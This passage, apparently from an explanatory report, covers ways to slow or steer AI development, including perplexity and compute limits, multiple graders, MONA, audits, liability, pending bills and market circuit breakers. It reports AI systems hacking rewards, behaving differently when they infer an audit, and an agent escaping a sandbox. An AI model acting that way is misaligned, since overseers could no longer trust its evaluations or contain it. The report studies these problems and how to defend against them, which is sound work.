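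In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held under a limit, a year's progress would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months). Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

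An example from Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrates the second objection: a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and its developer deliberately makes it give the correct word a probability a million times too low in one case out of a hundred. Its perplexity rises to about 11.5. If customers never need those cases, the model appears less capable but remains just as useful.

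The third objection matters most here because earlier sections linked reinforcement learning to reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in their comparisons that models exploited their instructions more often after reinforcement learning, and reward-seeking grew during the o3 run. A limit on perplexity could therefore slow AI progress while increasing the optimisation pressure that makes models harder to trust. The limit would also be a proxy for dangerous capability, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to get around it.

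The disagreement is only partial. According to Larsen and colleagues, the difficulties Pachocki lists include advances outside pretraining and comparing perplexity between companies. The proposal was also to base limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues think a simple perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other proposals, and could be part of a larger scheme.

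One alternative is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. A company might then relabel its research as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would prevent this. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work, since wrongly excluding an activity does more harm than wrongly including one. Counting everything a company does would be simpler and harder to evade, but it would leave companies unable to use their remaining computing power for safety work.

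So far, companies have slowed down only on their own. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, when an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that the company said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps show that a leading company can manage a short delay, but not that it could keep slowing down while its rivals didn't.

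### Using several measures, or changing them

People can make the target harder to game instead of reducing the optimisation pressure. One way is to use several graders and reward only what satisfies all of them. Suppose a trick has a 10% chance of fooling each of three graders. If their errors are independent, it fools all three 0.1% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it still fools them 10% of the time.

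*Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), found that using several reward models together reduced reward hacking, and that this worked better when the models were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. But some hacking remained, because all the models in a group sometimes made similar mistakes. Adding more reward models trained on similar data may therefore give little extra protection.

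Another way is to keep changing the measure. In the calculation by Gao and colleagues, replacing a proxy reward model several times during training preserved gains that a single proxy would have lost. A company can also keep some tests secret, as SpecBench does, so that an agent can't optimise for them. But changing a test makes it harder to compare results from year to year, and the new test may have worse flaws than the old one.

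Developers often wait until they see an exploit and then correct the reward. *MONA* says this is usually reasonable at present, but points out that it relies on assumptions that don't always hold, such as that developers will notice the exploit.

The method in *MONA* limits how far ahead the system plans. It trains the system to do well only on its next step, and an overseer judges whether that step seems wise in the long run. Steps that prepare to deceive the grader later are therefore rewarded only if they look good to the overseer, even if the deception eventually succeeds. However, the system may miss good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

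A simpler change is to stop rewarding improvement beyond a threshold. A reader of *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores. If pay rises with every extra mark, even good teachers gain by teaching to the test. With a threshold, good teachers who are confident of reaching it can concentrate on teaching well, while weaker teachers still have a reason to game the test. This works only if good teachers care about their pupils' education as well as their pay.

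### Independent audits

An auditor can check whether a high score reflects the true goal, but auditors respond to incentives too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

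For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence that independent auditing can reduce gaming, because the experiment compared similar factories and measured actual pollution, the true goal, as well as the reports. It also shows that an audit can become part of the gaming if the inspected company chooses and pays the auditor.

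Unlike a factory chimney, an AI model may behave differently when it is being audited, and recent models often infer that they may be in a test. Independence alone can't solve this, so auditors would also need access to records of how companies actually use their models. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used such records, but it took place after the harm.

### Making companies pay for harm

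*Liability* makes whoever causes harm pay for it. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it adds something that profit leaves out to a company's objective. Lawmakers don't need to predict each way of gaming a rule, because the company has a reason to look for dangers itself.

Some of the best evidence on how liability affects behaviour comes from medicine. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) studied US birth records from 1989 to 2001, when many states changed their laws on damages. Some states ended a rule that could make one wealthy defendant, such as a hospital, pay all the damages even if others were partly to blame. Doctors then had more reason to worry about their own share, and both complications and caesarean sections became less common. In states that limited damages for pain and suffering, both became more common. Liability therefore seems to improve behaviour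 when it falls on the person who makes the decision, though doctors and AI companies face very different risks.

Liability is least effective against catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected payment is only $1 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $10 million removing the risk, although society would gain if it did. Compulsory insurance could help, but only up to what insurers can pay. Liability also depends on courts still working after the disaster.

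### Bills and laws

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress. None was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require of companies:

| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
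| FRONTIER Act (revised), from Representative Lori Trahan | Proposed | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Proposed | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
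| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Requires records and monitoring for high-risk systems, and reports of serious incidents |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Puts binding obligations on companies that provide generative AI services |

The SAFE AI draft combines all three approaches. Its limits on capability growth would reduce pressure, liability would change the target, and the evaluators could notice problems early enough for someone to correct them. The government would employ the evaluators, which would avoid the conflict of interest in Gujarat. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

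Existing rules show that the choice of measure matters in law as well. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that number. A California law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26. Yet Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Computing power was a reasonable proxy for capability when lawmakers chose these thresholds, but better training methods have weakened the relationship, without developers having to game the thresholds.

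### Trading halts

A *circuit breaker* pauses trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give people time to find out what is happening and decide whether to buy. In the flash crash of 2010, prices began to recover soon after the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This suggests that pauses can help, but one case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

The evidence from whole markets is mixed. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the first threshold halted trading on four days. On one of them, 16 March, the index still closed 12% lower. The halts didn't stop prices from falling, but they may have prevented something worse. We can't observe what the market would have done without them.

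China's experience was much worse. A new system took effect on 4 January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index fell by 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, and again on 7 January within half an hour of the market opening. Regulators suspended the system from the following day, amid concern that it had sped up the selling it was meant to stop.

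The likely reason is that investors sell early if they fear being unable to sell later. Suppose an investor needs cash by the evening, and being stuck with the shares would cost 5. If there is a 10% chance that the market closes early, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5, so the investor might wait rather than sell now at a price that is 1 too low. If other people's selling raises the chance of closure to 40%, the expected cost of waiting rises to 2, and selling now is better. That sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor more reason to sell.

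Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model of trading. As the price approaches the threshold for closing the market, it becomes more volatile and more likely to fall that far than it would be without a circuit breaker. Because this result comes from a model, it can't establish how much of China's fall the circuit breaker caused. Chinese shares were already under pressure that week.

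China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors had good reason to expect the market to close. The US thresholds are much further apart. The comparison suggests that a restoring force can help or harm depending on details that look minor beforehand, and that people respond to a safeguard before it takes effect. An AI limit that companies could see coming might similarly encourage them to finish training their largest models before it began.

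### Acting before the evidence is complete

China's regulators at least corrected their mistake within a week. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI regulation will need to be this adaptable, because AI is a complex system, in which many parts interact and small changes can have large effects. For example, a power failure can bring down the internet, which can then cause further power failures. If many companies build on the same AI model, one flaw could cause failures in many places at once.

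They recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, which may require automated oversight because human inspectors can't check everything. They also recommend that rules change in response to new information, and that regulators sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as the interim results of a safety test, instead of waiting for a full study.

The argument for acting early depends on how harm grows. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units a week and a problem starts by doing 1 unit of harm a week. If the harm doubles every week, it will reach 1,024 units a week after ten weeks, while the precaution would have cost only 100 units in total. If the harm instead grows by 1 unit a week, it will reach just 11 units a week, and waiting for better evidence does much less damage. Critics often say that precautionary regulation gives up too many of the benefits of new technology.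 Kolt and colleagues answer that a cost-benefit analysis can favour precaution when harm would spread quickly through connected systems. They leave the question of which AI systems are like this to future work, so their paper offers principles rather than thresholds that a regulator could use.

Existing laws meet some of these conditions. The EU AI Act allows officials to amend certain provisions without rewriting the whole law, and it requires companies to supply information about their systems. But it doesn't specify what information should lead to an amendment. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. Vague criteria are also harder to game than precise ones. They are more critical of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects and so largely leaves out unpredictable ones.

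A regulator trying to restore stability also needs to know whether a disturbance will fade by itself. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models how public trust in government AI systems and controversy about those systems affect each other. In the simplest case, where trust has no effect on controversy, the size of a shock to controversy is multiplied at every step by the sum of two numbers, one for how long people remember past controversies and one for how strongly one controversy provokes the next. Over ten steps, a shock shrinks to 11% of its original size if these numbers are 0.5 and 0.3, but grows to 2.6 times its original size if they are 0.5 and 0.6.

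In this model, the starting level of trust doesn't affect whether a shock fades, so a government with high public trust can still be unstable. A campaign to restore trust would help only temporarily unless it also changed how controversies spread. Lai and colleagues emphasise that a stable system isn't necessarily fair, because the public might soon forget a serious injustice. The model is theoretical and they haven't estimated its parameters for any real country, so a regulator could use it to decide what to measure but not to tell whether a particular government is stable.

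### Who would control the limits

The race described in the previous section is the best argument for central limits. No team gains by being the only careful one, so voluntary restraint doesn't solve the problem, but a rule enforced on every team could. Altman and Brockman likewise say that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies aren't left behind.

The main objection is that whoever enforces the limits gains much power. A government that decides which models companies may release could favour its allies, or keep stronger systems for its own police and army. Limits could also protect the leading companies from smaller competitors, which are less able to afford the lawyers and safety tests that approval requires. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* itself says that a safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed", which is hard to reconcile with a proposal under which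 a few companies would agree on limits for everyone. In the worst case, limits meant to prevent one lasting catastrophe would help create another, the oppressive central control that Schmachtenberger describes.

The winner of an unrestricted race could end up with more power than any regulator, so avoiding limits doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed. The danger of central limits also depends on their design. A limit that applies to government systems as well as private ones, expires unless the legislature renews it, and allows companies to appeal to a court is much harder to abuse than one that an official can change at will. But each of these checks takes time, and Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act quickly, with discretion, on incomplete evidence. The freedom a regulator needs to stop a fast-moving disaster also allows it to make serious mistakes or serve its own interests.

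The three US proposals would let a regulator within a government department that answers to the president block models. None would override stronger state laws, so states could still protect their residents if the regulator were too lenient. This would do little to help a company or state that thought the regulator was too strict.
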